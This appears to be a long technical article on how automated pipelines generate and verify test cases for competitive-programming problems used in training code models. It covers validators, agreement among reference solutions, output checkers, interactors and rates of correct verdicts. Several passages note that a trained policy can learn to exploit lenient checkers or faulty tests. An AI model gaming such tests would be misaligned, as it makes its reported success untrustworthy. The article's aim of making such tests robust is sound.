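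Checking that such a list is possible more or less means solving the problem, so the prompt tells the model to check only n and the length of the list. Such a validator accepts 0, 5, 0, although the second sum cannot be more than 2. He et al. argue that a generator can easily avoid such mistakes by starting from a permutation and calculating the sums. This is sensible for generators, and their next prompt warns the model that the validator may not cover every constraint. But HardTestGen also has GPT-4o write up to ten inputs directly, and it could get the sums wrong in those. For these inputs, the pipeline could use the reference solution for most of the checking. It would run the solution on the list, recalculate the sums from the permutation the solution prints, and reject the input if they differ from the list.

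HardTestGen ended up with no valid inputs for about 1,200 (3.72%) of the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues tried. The figure doesn't show whether the generators printed only illegal inputs for these problems or the validators rejected legal ones.

### A missing check on one number

Codeforces 1141A, a problem from HardTestGen, shows the effect a missing constraint check can have. The program counts the multiplications by 2 or 3 that turn n into m, where n ≤ m ≤ 500 million.

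The validator that He and colleagues publish for this problem splits the input into two whole numbers and checks that n is between 1 and 500 million. It then returns true without comparing m with the limit or with n.

The generator for the possible cases starts from an n of up to 100 million and often produces an m above the limit. Its last multiplication may triple a number just under 500 million, so m can be nearly 1.5 billion. The published validator accepts all of these inputs.

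Many correct programs would handle these inputs, for example by dividing m by n and counting the factors of 2 and 3, but others would not. One simple correct program starts at n and explores every sequence of multiplications, trying 3 and then 2 at each step and keeping the better result. It ends a sequence when it reaches m, which gives an answer, or when it passes m. Even for n = 1 and the largest legal m, this takes only about 20 million steps, which a C++ program finishes in well under a second.

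The programmer can safely store the numbers as 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. The program multiplies only numbers smaller than m, so on a legal input no result reaches 1.5 billion.

Now suppose the generator picks n = 67,108,864 and multiplies by 3, 2 and 3. The result is m = 1,207,959,552, more than twice the limit. A reference solution that uses division prints 3, which becomes the expected output. The exploring program finds sequences of three multiplications too, but it carries on looking for a shorter one and reaches 805,306,368. This is still less than m, so it multiplies by 3 again, and the result no longer fits. On most computers, a 32-bit number that overflows wraps around, so the stored value is off by 4,294,967,296:

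| Multiplication | Exact result | Stored 32-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| 805,306,368 × 3 | 2,415,919,104 | −1,879,048,192 |
| −1,879,048,192 × 3 | −5,637,144,576 | −1,342,177,280 |
| −1,342,177,280 × 3 | −4,026,531,840 | 268,435,456 |
| 268,435,456 × 3 | 805,306,368 | 805,306,368 |

The sequence returns to its starting value after four multiplications, and none of the stored values is greater than m, so the program never stops following it. The program keeps making recursive calls until it overflows the call stack and crashes.

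This n makes the loop easy to follow, but other values also cause overflow. The program overflows whenever it reaches a number above about 716 million that is still below m, which cannot happen on a legal input.

Running the sample inputs would not have exposed this validator's error, because their values of m are legal. A nearly legal input such as 1 500000001 would have exposed it if whoever labelled the input remembered the limit on m. Comparing several reference solutions might not have helped, since any that use division would output 3.

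### How often validators are wrong

None of these systems has a reported direct error rate for its validators, such as the share of illegal inputs they accept or legal inputs they reject. Wang and colleagues say that their validator agent makes mistakes much less often than their generator agent and that only a small number of illegal inputs remain, but they give no figure for either claim.

Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence from their 720 recent Codeforces problems. With the full system, 1.2% of correct programs failed the tests. When they stopped using the labelled inputs to choose between validators, the share rose to 1.3%. They argue that even a gain of 0.1 percentage points matters, but the margin of error is 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much validation itself helps, because it removed only the choice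 between candidate validators. It used GPT-5, whose first attempt at a validator may usually be good enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the selection helps weaker models more, which seems plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it.

*CodeHacker* uses an agent that attacks its own validators and repairs them before using them. People had to write or fix a validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for harder problems. One example is a problem whose input graph is guaranteed to contain a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every node exactly once. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for large graphs in general, so a human expert may not be able to validate it either. It is safer to have the generator build the path first and then add the other edges.

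For the finished *CodeHacker* benchmark, people reviewed every validator that the agent had modified. Expert programmers then examined 600 randomly chosen inputs and found no illegal ones, which suggests that fewer than about 0.5% of the benchmark's inputs are illegal. Because this check came after the human review, it doesn't show how many illegal inputs the model's validators would have accepted without that review. It also covered only inputs that the validators had accepted, so it could not reveal legal inputs that they had wrongly rejected.

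## Choosing reference solutions and computing the expected outputs

The main reason to trust the expected outputs is that an online judge once accepted the program that printed them.

### What "accepted" guarantees

An accepted program gave acceptable answers, within the time and memory limits, on the tests that one judge had at the time. It may still fail on other inputs. On Codeforces, a later hack can overturn the accepted verdict.

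This guarantee is weaker for model-written tests than for the judge's own tests, because the model is used to generate unusual inputs, including some that aren't in the judge's tests, and nobody has checked the reference solution on those.

Suppose a problem gives a whole number n up to 10¹⁸ and asks for the largest whole number whose square is at most n. For n = 10, the answer is 3. Many programmers would call their language's square-root function and round down. The usual function uses floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits, so it can't represent 10¹⁸ − 1 exactly. The computer rounds this n up to 10¹⁸, and the program prints 1,000,000,000 instead of 999,999,999.

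The mistake appears only when n is large and just below a perfect square, which happens for fewer than one random n in ten million. A judge whose tests consist of small numbers and random large ones will almost certainly accept the program. A model that writes hacking inputs might well try a number one less than a perfect square, and the accepted program would then supply a wrong expected output.

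Acceptance also depends on the judge's computers. In ABC139C, the problem about walking right along a row of squares, a function may count the moves from one square by calling itself on the next, as long as the height doesn't rise. On random heights the calls nest about ten deep at most. On 100,000 steadily falling heights they nest 100,000 deep, and at 100 bytes a call they need 10 MB of stack memory. A judge that allows this much will accept the program, but the same program crashes on a Linux machine with the common default limit of 8 MB.

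The environment in which a solution runs can affect whether it passes. Fu and colleagues ran Python solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems on the public tests in two sandboxes, which are systems for running untrusted code safely. 6,851 solutions passed in Firejail, a common sandbox, and 7,058 passed in the team's own system, so the outcome depended on the sandbox for at least 207 problems. About one solution in seven failed even in the team's system. Fu and colleagues don't break down the causes, which may include problems with several right answers.

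### Which programs to run first

Many problems have programs from more than one source, and He and colleagues rank these sources by reliability:

| Source | Reliability | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder programs that the site accepted | High | Some need AtCoder's own code library |
| Correct programs in CodeContests | High | None |
| Community-written editorials on Luogu, a Chinese judge | Medium | Some lack complete code, but code that compiles and runs is very likely correct |
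| TACO programs that pass all of TACO's tests | Medium | The tests let some wrong programs through |
| Other TACO programs | Low | Some are correct, because the tests also fail correct programs |

He et al. don't explain why they rate the CodeContests programs highly. The reason is probably that the labels come from a real judge, since they took only Codeforces problems from that dataset. TACO's "verified" programs have passed only a home-made substitute for the judge's tests. If those tests contain no large inputs, a program that gives wrong answers on large inputs can pass them and then supply wrong expected outputs for a new set that includes such inputs.

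HardTestGen runs up to eight programs per problem, taking them from the most reliable sources first. It uses the reliability ranking only to select programs, so a high-rated program's output gets no more weight than a low-rated one's. Many problems also have few sources to choose from. Of the 13 sites in the dataset, only Codeforces and AtCoder have a high-rated source. Problems from Luogu, UVa and SPOJ rely on Luogu editorials, and those from the other eight sites, including LeetCode and CodeChef, have only TACO programs.

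Fu and colleagues require at least two reference solutions per problem, without ranking their sources, and rerun them on the tests supplied with the problem. This removes mislabeled programs and programs that don't work in the sandbox, but it can't find mistakes that the supplied tests miss.

### How many solutions must agree

The simplest policy is to treat one program's outputs as correct. Wang and colleagues do this for *CodeContests+*, and *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* uses a single C++ program that a judge accepted. *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft Research dataset, also treats the reference solution's output as correct for human-written problems.

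Other systems run several programs and use only outputs on which they agree. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), which trains a model to find inputs that tell two programs apart, asks for a large majority. The rules differ a good deal:

| System | Reference solutions per problem | Condition for using an output |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeContests+* | 1 | None beyond a legal input |
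| Klear-CodeTest | 2 | Both print the same output within the time and memory limits |
| HardTestGen | Up to 8 | Two programs give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs |
| *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* | Several | A large fraction agree on the input |
| AlphaCode | 30 | All 30 print the same output |
| *CodeContests-O* | Every program known to be correct | All of them give the expected output |

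Unlike the other rules, HardTestGen's rule judges a pair of programs over the whole set of inputs. With 50 inputs, a pair may disagree on up to four and still qualify. He and colleagues then build the tests from the outputs on which the pair agrees. Eight programs form 28 pairs, and the rule as they describe it requires only one pair to qualify, not a majority of the eight programs to agree. Two programs with the same mistake could therefore qualify even if the other six are right. Running the more reliable sources first makes this less likely.

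A problem could also enter the pipeline with only one program. He and colleagues don't explain what they did when there was no second program to compare its outputs with.

The condition in *CodeContests-O* is the strictest, and it depends on the labels being right. Li and colleagues report that the training problems in the original CodeContests have on average about 330 programs each labeled correct in C++, Python and Java. If one of those programs is actually wrong, it can cause a valid test to be rejected.

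### How Klear-CodeTest uses disagreement

Fu and colleagues also use disagreement to repair the input generators. They give their model the problem statement and an accepted program, and it writes two generators, one for 80 regular inputs and one for 20 corner cases, such as the smallest and largest values.

The prompts instruct the model to work out how fast the accepted program is and then guess which slower methods a contestant might try. They also include suggested inputs for common kinds of problem. For trees, one suggestion is a complete binary tree with each node replaced by a chain of √n nodes, which makes the tree both deep and branching. For problems about factors, the suggestion is to use numbers with as many divisors as possible.

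The generators run without time or memory limits. The two reference solutions then run on each input under the problem's limits. If their outputs match, the system stores the input and output. If the outputs differ, or if either solution runs out of time or memory, the model receives the error and revises the generator. About 80% of the problems met the requirements within two rounds of repair. The third round added very little, so Fu and colleagues stopped there.

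An accepted program should finish on any legal input, so enforcing the limits makes sense. But a timeout may occur only because the sandbox is slower than the judge, and the model may then shrink a legal input that would have caught slow programs.

### What agreement gains and costs

If a reference solution is wrong on 2% of inputs and its errors are independent, a set of 100 tests built from its outputs has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong expected output.

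Suppose two such solutions run on every input, and the software drops any input on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of inputs. A wrong answer survives only if both solutions print it, so 0.04% is an upper limit. The probability of at least one wrong answer in 100 tests is then at most 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. Over 1,000 problems, the second solution reduces the number of spoiled test sets from about 867 to at most 39.

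On 3.9% of inputs (2 × 0.02 × 0.98), exactly one of the two programs is wrong, so the software drops only about four tests in every hundred.

Requiring more programs to agree soon does more harm than good. With 30 independent programs of this quality, a shared wrong answer is practically impossible. But all 30 are right on only 0.98³⁰, or 55%, of inputs, so a rule like AlphaCode's would discard nearly half the inputs.

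The 2% is only an assumption, and the assumption of independence is weaker still. An accepted program tends to be right on every ordinary input and wrong on one particular kind, rather than making scattered mistakes, as with the square roots.

### Shared bugs

The square-root mistake shows that checking for agreement can fail completely. Every program that uses the floating-point function on 10¹⁸ − 1 prints the same wrong answer, 1,000,000,000, so the programs agree whether there are two of them or 30. The test goes into the set with that answer, and a correct program that finds the root with whole-number arithmetic fails it.

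Even rare shared mistakes can make a test set wrong. If two solutions give the same wrong output on 0.5% of inputs, a set of 100 tests has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one wrong expected output. This is about ten times the chance with independent errors, and adding more programs with the same bug doesn't reduce it.

Contestants can share bugs because they read the same editorials, copy the same library code and call the same built-in functions. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing programs that differ, for example in language or algorithm, instead of adding more. A C++ program and a Python program are still a poor pair if both call the square-root function, because they can make the same rounding error. Pairing a program that calls the function with one that searches for the root using whole numbers would expose the error.

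### When the filter removes the hard inputs

If the two programs do differ, they disagree on 10¹⁸ − 1 and the software drops that input. No correct program loses its reward, but the test that would have caught the square-root mistake is gone, so any program the policy writes with that mistake can now pass.

Accepted programs rarely disagree on easy inputs, so the legal inputs that an agreement rule removes are disproportionately hard ones. They include inputs that break an accepted program, which are the kind that hackers on Codeforces look for.

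The recursive program for ABC139C can cause the same loss. If the stack limit is too low, it crashes on steadily falling heights, while a second solution prints the right answer. Their outputs differ only on the input that catches the slow program, which tries every starting square. Klear-CodeTest's rule would drop that input and ask the model to change the generator.

HardTestGen's rule could accept or reject this pair, depending on whether the software removes duplicate inputs first. The problem has 10 direct inputs, 20 random ones and 30 from the three hacking generators, ten of which are copies of the falling heights. If the duplicates stayed and the pair disagreed on those ten, it would agree on 50 of 60 inputs, or 83%, so the rule would reject it and the pipeline would need another pair. If the duplicates were removed, the pair would disagree on only one of 33 inputs. The rule would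 then accept the pair, and the set would lose its only test that catches the slow program.

When accepted programs disagree on an input, a majority rule can keep the test, while a unanimity rule drops it. If seven of eight programs handle 10¹⁸ − 1 correctly, the majority rule stores the right answer and the unanimity rule loses a good test. If seven of the eight use the floating-point function, the majority rule stores a wrong answer, which the unanimity rule avoids. Unanimity seems safer for training, because a wrong answer can make a whole problem useless, while a missing test lets through only the incorrect programs that no other test catches. It would be better still to have a person or another program examine the inputs that cause disagreement, since each may be a good test.

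It is hard to tell how many good tests these filters remove. Klear-CodeTest has a target of 100 inputs per problem, and its released problems average 86 tests, but Fu and colleagues don't report how many of the missing inputs were legal.

### Whether agreement can replace validators

Fu and colleagues present agreement between reference solutions as an alternative to the validators in *CodeContests+*. They argue that an input can pass every format and constraint check and still make two correct programs print different outputs, for instance because of rounding errors or because the problem allows several right answers. Running the solutions reveals these inputs, which a validator can't detect.

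This is a good reason to compare solutions, but the inputs still need checking. In the multiplication problem, reference solutions that use division agree on an m above the limit, but the exploring program can crash on it, even though it is correct on every legal input. A validator that checks the limit rejects such an input.

About a third of the AlphaCode tests failed Wang and colleagues' validators even though 30 programs had agreed on each one, which also suggests that agreement doesn't guarantee a valid test. Agreement between only two programs is a weaker check. Klear-CodeTest may also need a strong validity check, because Fu and colleagues list "invalid inputs" among the characteristics of corner cases.

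Validators check only inputs, so they miss wrong expected outputs. The input 10¹⁸ − 1 is legal, so a validator accepts it, and if the single reference solution uses the floating-point function, its wrong answer goes into the test set. A second solution that uses integer arithmetic would expose the error.

Fu and colleagues' evaluation doesn't show whether agreement is enough. They compare their tests with those in CodeContests, not with tests from a version of their own system that has validators. They also describe a program as correct only if it passes every test in the evaluation, including their own. A correct program that failed on an illegal input would therefore count as a wrong program that the tests had correctly rejected.

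The two checks catch different mistakes, and running both takes little extra work once the programs exist. HardTestGen runs both, and its agreement rule can remove some wrong answers and some illegal inputs that the validator missed.

### How many problems are left

Relying on human solutions rules out problems that have none. He et al. began with 47,100 problems and removed those with no reference solution or with an unusual way of reading input and printing output, which left 32,500. HardTestGen produced tests for 26,600 of these, or 81.9%.

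The main reasons for failure, as shares of the 32,500, were:

| Reason | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All the reference solutions were wrong | 6.62% | 2,150 |
| No output survived the agreement rule | 5.85% | 1,900 |
| No input was valid | 3.72% | 1,200 |

The first figure is surprisingly high for programs that supposedly solve the problems. It partly reflects the weaker sources, since the dataset includes TACO programs that fail TACO's own tests. Some programs may also be correct but incomplete or dependent on a missing library, as the notes by He and colleagues on Luogu and AtCoder suggest.

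Problems in the second row don't necessarily have bad solutions either. If a problem has several right answers and the function that compares outputs is faulty, correct programs will seem to disagree on almost every input. It makes sense to drop such a problem, because the same faulty function would later grade the policy's programs.

The initial selection removed 14,600 problems, about two and a half times as many as all later failures combined. Better generators and validators can't recover the problems that have no reference solution. The hardest problems were probably removed more often, since fewer people solve them and that leaves fewer accepted programs to choose from.

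Fu and colleagues lost a much smaller share of problems after their initial selection. Of the 28,315 problems with at least two working reference solutions, they released 27,965 (98.8%) with tests. Their stricter entry condition probably explains much of the difference, because it removed problems with unreliable solutions before generation began.

Li and colleagues say that complex input formats kept them from generating the full 200 tests for 6.3% of AlphaCode's problems. That figure fits the two sets of problems reserved for evaluation, which average 190 and 193 generated tests per problem. It can't include the training problems, which average only 79.1. If 93.7% of them had 200 tests, the average would be at least 187.

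### Problems that no human has solved

A newly invented problem has no accepted solution, so the method can't be used on it as it stands. Developers who have a model write new problems because they want more than the contest sites can offer for training also have to get the expected outputs from model-written programs.

He and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and doesn't have to meet the time limit. Such a program is often much easier to write correctly than a fast one. In one AtCoder problem, two rows of cards contain letters and blanks, each blank can become any of seven letters, and a solution must decide whether the rows can be rearranged to match. The brute-force program tries every way of filling the blanks. Ten blanks in one row can be filled in about 282 million ways, so the program can supply answers only for short rows.

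The set therefore has ten small tests with answers from the brute-force program, and one test of the maximum size with no stored answer. A program passes the large test if it prints anything within the time limit. The large test catches slow programs, but not fast ones that go wrong only on large numbers.

On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample programs each, 17.67% of the wrong programs passed these tests and 2.19% of the correct ones failed. With AceCoder, a baseline in which a model writes the inputs and answers directly, the figures were 32.49% and 2.59%. The brute-force program mainly helped catch more wrong programs.

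Other systems compare the outputs of several model-written programs. *CP-Agent* (2026), which checks its own contest solutions before submitting them, takes a majority vote among independently written brute-force programs because any one of them may be wrong. *X-Coder* (2026) and *rStar-Coder* use a vote among model-written solutions to set the expected outputs of tests for invented problems. *rStar-Coder*'s voted answers matched those of human solutions on 96.8% of 3,150 inputs.

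A brute-force program doesn't need a fast algorithm, but its author still has to read the problem correctly. If a model overlooks the word "distinct" in the second-largest-value problem, its brute-force program will have the same mistake. Several programs from the same model may all share it, and outputs based on the misreading will then win the vote.

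## Accepting answers that differ from the reference output

Even if every stored output is right, an exact comparison can reject correct programs on problems with several right answers, such as topological sorting. Suppose a graph has arrows from nodes 1 and 2 to node 3. Both 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 are valid topological orders. A reference solution that keeps the available nodes in a queue (first in, first out) prints the first order, while a correct program that uses a stack (last in, first out) prints the second.

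Two correct programs may choose the same order for one small graph by chance, but they are unlikely to do so for dozens of graphs unless they break ties the same way. The policy would then earn rewards only by copying one contestant's arbitrary choices.

A second reference solution doesn't fix this. If both solutions use a queue, they both output 1, 2, 3, even though the other order is also valid. If one uses a stack, the outputs differ and an exact comparison drops the graph. The remaining tests are then mostly graphs with only one valid order, such as a chain of nodes, and a program that just follows the arrows from the first node would pass them.

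Wang et al. estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers. He et al. report that 25.4% of the problems in their dataset, or roughly 6,800, need a custom function to judge outputs. The two figures count different things. The second covers 13 sites, and GPT-4o decided whether plain text comparison was enough for each problem, so it can also include problems with a single answer that programs may print in different ways.

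### Comparing text and numbers

Even a problem with one right answer needs some tolerance for spacing. The default function in HardTestGen removes spaces from the end of each line and blank lines from the end of the output, then compares the text. Wang and colleagues give their checker agent a set of ready-made checkers to choose from, including a strict full-text comparison (fcmp) and one that splits the output into words and numbers and ignores the white space between them (wcmp). If the stored output is "3 1", these rules give different verdicts:

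| The program prints | fcmp | HardTestGen's default | wcmp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1, then an extra space | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 3 and 1 with two spaces between them | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 3 and 1 on separate lines | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 1 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A forgiving rule can accept wrong answers. If the task is to draw a triangle out of stars and spaces, for example, wcmp accepts a drawing with every star pushed to the left. Other ready-made checkers compare whole numbers or ignore the difference between "YES" and "Yes".

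Decimal answers need a numeric tolerance. Three of the ready-made checkers accept an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. For a tolerance ε, a stored answer a and a printed answer p, the rule is

|p − a| ≤ ε × max(1, |a|).

With ε = 10⁻⁶, a program may therefore be off by 1 when the answer is a million, but only by 0.000001 when the answer is below 1. If the stored answer is 0.3333333333 and the program prints 0.333333, the difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The 10⁻⁶ checker accepts this and the 10⁻⁹ checker rejects it, so the agent has to use the tolerance in the problem statement.

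The stored answer has a rounding error of its own. Suppose the true answer is 0.5 and the statement allows errors of up to 10⁻⁶. A reference solution may print 0.5000008 and a correct program 0.4999992. Both are within the allowed error, but they differ by 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the checker rejects the correct program. A careful problem setter can avoid this by computing the answers with extra precision, but an ordinary accepted program only had to be precise enough to pass.

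### A checker that never reads the reference output

If a problem has many correct outputs, a checker can verify the program's answer directly from the input. He et al. publish a checker that GPT-4o wrote for Codeforces 1096A, which gives a range from l to r and asks for two different numbers x and y in it such that x divides y. One input can contain up to 1,000 of these ranges.

The checker reads the ranges from the input and splits the program's output into lines. There must be as many lines as ranges. For each line, it then checks that:

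1. the line contains exactly two whole numbers, x and y
2. both numbers lie between l and r
3. x and y are different
4. dividing y by x leaves no remainder.

The checker returns false if any check fails or if the text can't be read as numbers. It receives the reference output, as all of HardTestGen's judging functions do, but never uses it.

One of the published test inputs has the ranges 1 to 10, 2 to 8 and 3 to 10. The first range has 17 valid pairs, the second has 5, and the third has 4: (3, 6), (3, 9), (4, 8) and (5, 10). This small input therefore has 17 × 5 × 4 = 340 correct outputs. A reference solution might always print l and 2l, giving (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). Another correct program might halve r, round down, and print the result and its double, giving (5, 10), (4, 8) and (5, 10). An exact comparison fails the second program on all three ranges, while the checker accepts both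 programs.

The reference output is unnecessary here because all valid pairs are equally good and the statement guarantees that every range contains one, so a program never has to report that there is none.

A checking function that ignores the reference output weakens HardTestGen's agreement rule, which uses the same function to compare the outputs of two reference solutions. If the software passes the first solution's output as the candidate and the second's as the reference, the function checks only the first, so a valid first output counts as agreement even if the second is nonsense. Later grading is unaffected because the function never reads the stored output, but agreement between the two programs is then no stronger evidence than one program's correct answer.

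### When the checker still needs the reference

A checker can often verify a proposed solution easily but can't determine whether any solution exists. In one example from He and colleagues, only some edges of a graph have a direction. The program must give every undirected edge a direction so that the graph has no cycle, or print "NO" if that is impossible. To judge a "NO", the checker checks whether the reference solution found an answer. If both answers are "YES", it examines the program's graph instead of comparing it with the reference's.

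The model is prompted to check that the edges exist in the input and that the graph has no cycle. Taken literally, these checks are too lenient, because a program can pass them by leaving out an edge. Suppose the input has directed edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and an undirected edge between 1 and 3. The right answer directs the last edge from 1 to 3, because the other direction would close a cycle, but a program that prints only the first two edges also passes. The checker must also verify that every input edge appears exactly once and that the edges already directed in the input keep their direction.

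The reference output is also necessary when a problem requires the best solution. In the garden problem from Wang and colleagues, several plans for laying the concrete may tie for the fewest flowers destroyed, so the program prints both the number of flowers and the plan. The agent's checker adds up the flowers under the plan's concrete and compares the sum with the printed number. It also checks that the concrete covers the important squares and connects them. The only value it takes from the reference output is the minimum number of flowers destroyed. Without that number, it would have to solve the problem itself to determine whether another plan destroys fewer flowers.

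This checker compares the program's total with the reference's minimum before it checks coverage and connections. If the total is lower, the checker stops and returns the verdict that testlib reserves for mistakes by the jury. That verdict makes sense for a valid plan, which would prove that the reference solution missed the optimum. But a program that prints 0 and an empty plan also gets it, instead of "wrong answer". The program earns no reward if the training software counts only accepted outputs, but anyone who uses these verdicts to find faulty reference solutions will get false alarms. Moving the comparison to the end would fix this.

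For other problems, the checker needs the reference but not the input. If the answer is a list whose order doesn't matter, the checker can sort both lists and compare them. The prompt in HardTestGen recommends this in one place and a set comparison in another. A set keeps only one copy of each value, so a set comparison treats 3, 3, 1 and 3, 1 as equal, while comparing the sorted lists detects the extra 3.

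### What the tests of checkers can detect

A model can fail to identify that a problem has several right answers. Even when it does, the checker it writes may reject some right answers or accept wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues test each checker on the samples from the problem statement, as they do with validators. They use the sample output as both the program's output and the reference answer. This can expose a checker that crashes, misreads the format or enforces a condition that isn't in the statement.

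However, the two outputs in this test are identical, so a plain text comparison always passes, even for topological sorting. So do all three numeric tolerances and a checker that accepts everything. Wang and colleagues say that most checker errors occur in problems with several correct answers and that these errors more often reject right answers than accept wrong ones. Their test can catch such an error only if the checker also rejects the sample's own answer.

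HardTestGen's agreement rule is better at catching checkers that reject right answers, because they make accepted programs seem to disagree. The rule can't catch a checker that accepts wrong answers, since the programs then seem to agree.

Fu and colleagues add a review by a language model. The model first decides whether a problem needs a custom checker and, if so, writes one in Python. It then receives the problem and the code, looks for mistakes and returns a corrected version. The review prompt includes questions such as whether the checker handles boundary conditions and returns false for malformed output.

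They tried this on 700 problems that needed a custom checker, sampled from the data of Open-R1, an open reproduction of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model. They generated 100 tests per problem and called a checker valid if its pass rate was above 95%:

| | Valid checkers | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 334 | 47.7% |
| After the review | 426 | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 27.5%, which is the relative increase in valid checkers. The gain is 13.1 percentage points. The review helped, but 274 checkers, or 39%, still fell short. A valid checker can also fail up to four of the 100 tests, and if one of those tests stays in the test set, a correct program can lose its reward.

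The paper doesn't say whose outputs the checkers judged. If they came from correct programs, a checker that accepted everything would have a 100% pass rate and count as valid. Fu and colleagues say the second stage mainly added stricter validity checks and more reasonable error tolerances, which reduced false positives. But stricter checks can't raise the pass rate on correct outputs, so the higher number of valid checkers isn't evidence that fewer wrong outputs get through. To measure that, they would have to run the checkers on outputs known to be wrong.

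AutoCode does test its checkers for leniency. Zhou and colleagues use 40 labelled cases to choose the best of three checkers, as they do with validators. Each case has a legal input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference solution's output and the verdict a good checker should give.

For the three-node graph at the start of this section, such cases could include 2, 1, 3, which a checker should accept, and 3, 1, 2, which it should reject. A third case could be 1, 3, which leaves out a node. A checker that only tests whether the printed nodes are in a valid order would wrongly accept it and lose a point. As with the validators, this works only if the model writes such a case and labels it correctly.

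Solvita, by Li and colleagues, accepts a generated test set only if an independent judge certifies a large enough share of the tests. The judge is a custom checker if there is one, otherwise a correct solution, and failing that an exact comparison. If a problem has several right answers, the system also requires evidence from a custom checker, so an exact comparison alone can't certify the tests. But the agent that builds the tests also writes the checker, and a lenient checker makes the required share easier to reach. The published conditions require evidence from the checker but don't require the checker to reject any wrong output.

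Engineers could also test a checker by damaging correct outputs and seeing whether it rejects them. For example, they could delete a node from a topological order, swap two connected nodes, or submit the answer to a different input. These changes occasionally produce another correct answer, so a person or a second checker would have to review the outputs that the first checker accepts. The effort seems worthwhile because a policy can learn to exploit a lenient checker. CodeHacker also refines its checkers as part of its attacks on existing tests.

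### Interactive problems

In an interactive problem, the program sends queries to an interactor, a judging program that holds hidden data, and works out the answer from the replies. The number of queries is usually limited. Wang and colleagues removed these problems from their dataset.

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hidden array of eight zeros and ones, in which the program must find the position of the third zero. Each query asks for the sum of a stretch of the array. Suppose the array is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The first four values sum to 2, so they contain two zeros and the third zero is further right. The first six sum to 4, so they still contain only two zeros. The first seven also sum to 4, so the seventh value is the third zero, and the program has found it in three queries. A program that asks about one position at a time needs seven queries,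 and fails if the limit is smaller, even though its answer is right.

Other correct programs may make different queries, so a stored transcript of the reference solution's queries can't serve as the expected output. The interactor must answer any legal query, enforce the limit and check the final answer. It has the hidden array, so it doesn't need a reference solution to supply that answer. Human programs are still useful for testing the interactor.

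Zhou and colleagues use a model to write three interactors, then test each one with a reference solution and a set of mutants, which are copies of that solution with small mistakes. The model also writes the mutants. It might change "less than" to "less than or equal to", shift a position by one or remove a check. The system gives priority to interactors that accept the reference solution, and among these it keeps the one that rejects the most mutants.

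Testing an interactor with only one correct program does little to show whether it is too strict. An interactor that accepted only the reference solution's exact queries would pass that program and reject every mutant that made different queries. It would score highly, then reject other correct programs. Some mutants may also still be correct, because a small change doesn't always affect the result, and an interactor gets credit for rejecting those too. Zhou and colleagues evaluate AutoCode on 720 problems, including interactive ones, but don't report results for the interactive problems separately.

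For InteractBench, Li and colleagues used more human programs. They collected 322 interactive problems and tested each one's interactor on 15 accepted submissions, 15 rejected submissions and 15 mutants. The interactor had to match the official verdict on all 30 human submissions and reject all the mutants. Language models wrote the interactors and revised them after failures. Experienced competitive programmers took over for the 31 problems (about 10%) where three rounds weren't enough.

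Some problem statements allow an adaptive interactor, which doesn't fix the hidden data in advance. It can choose any reply consistent with its earlier ones to make the program's task as hard as possible. This prevents a program with a poor strategy from passing by lucky guesses. Li and colleagues use an adaptive interactor only if the statement permits it, since otherwise it could make a correct randomised program run out of queries.

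An interactor that demands one exact sequence of queries is very unlikely to accept all 15 accepted submissions, but this test is less likely to expose rarer mistakes. If an interactor wrongly rejected 10% of correct programs, 15 randomly chosen ones would all pass about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The models also used failures on these submissions to repair the interactors, so perfect agreement at the end isn't an independent measurement. As a further check, Li and colleagues manually submitted five model-written programs per problem to the official judges, where the sites allowed it, and compared the verdicts with their own.

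## Testing the tests against programs known to be right or wrong

Contest sites have already judged millions of human submissions, and a good set of tests should give the same verdicts. Engineers can therefore run a new set on some of these submissions and compare the results. This checks the inputs, the expected outputs and the checker together, as they will be used to train the policy.

For each problem, software runs the labelled submissions on the tests and calculates the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). The engineer then keeps the tests, repairs them or drops the problem.

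For *CodeContests+*, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem and left out problems with fewer than ten of either kind. This gave 1.72 million submissions for 10,166 problems. Comparing their tests with the original CodeContests tests took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. Their high-quality subset includes only problems with a TPR and TNR of at least 0.9. They also publish both rates for each problem, so other developers can choose a different threshold.

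A threshold of 0.9 can still let many wrong programs pass. If only 8 of the policy's 200 programs for a hard problem are correct, rates of exactly 0.9 mean that about 7 correct programs and 19 wrong ones pass, so only 27% of the rewards go to correct programs. The tests may also fail every correct program of one kind, such as those that use recursion, and then the policy never gets a reward for a correct program of that kind.

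### Finding the fault behind a low rate

A low TPR points to faulty tests, but it doesn't show whether the fault lies in an input, an expected output or the checker. An engineer can often tell by looking at what the correct programs do on the test they fail:

| Behaviour of the correct programs | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Nearly all print the same output, which differs from the stored one | Wrong expected output |
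| They print different outputs, all of them valid | Missing or overly strict checker |
| Many crash, time out or print nonsense | Illegal input |
| Only a few fail | Illegal input that most programs tolerate, a wrong label, or a difference between the sandbox and the judge |

It helps to check each test separately. When a single wrong expected output brings the TPR close to zero, a rule based only on the problem's two rates drops the whole problem, even though deleting that test would fix it.

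*CodeHacker* used the same Windows compilers and compiler settings as Codeforces, including 256 MB of stack memory, to avoid differences between its sandbox and the judge.

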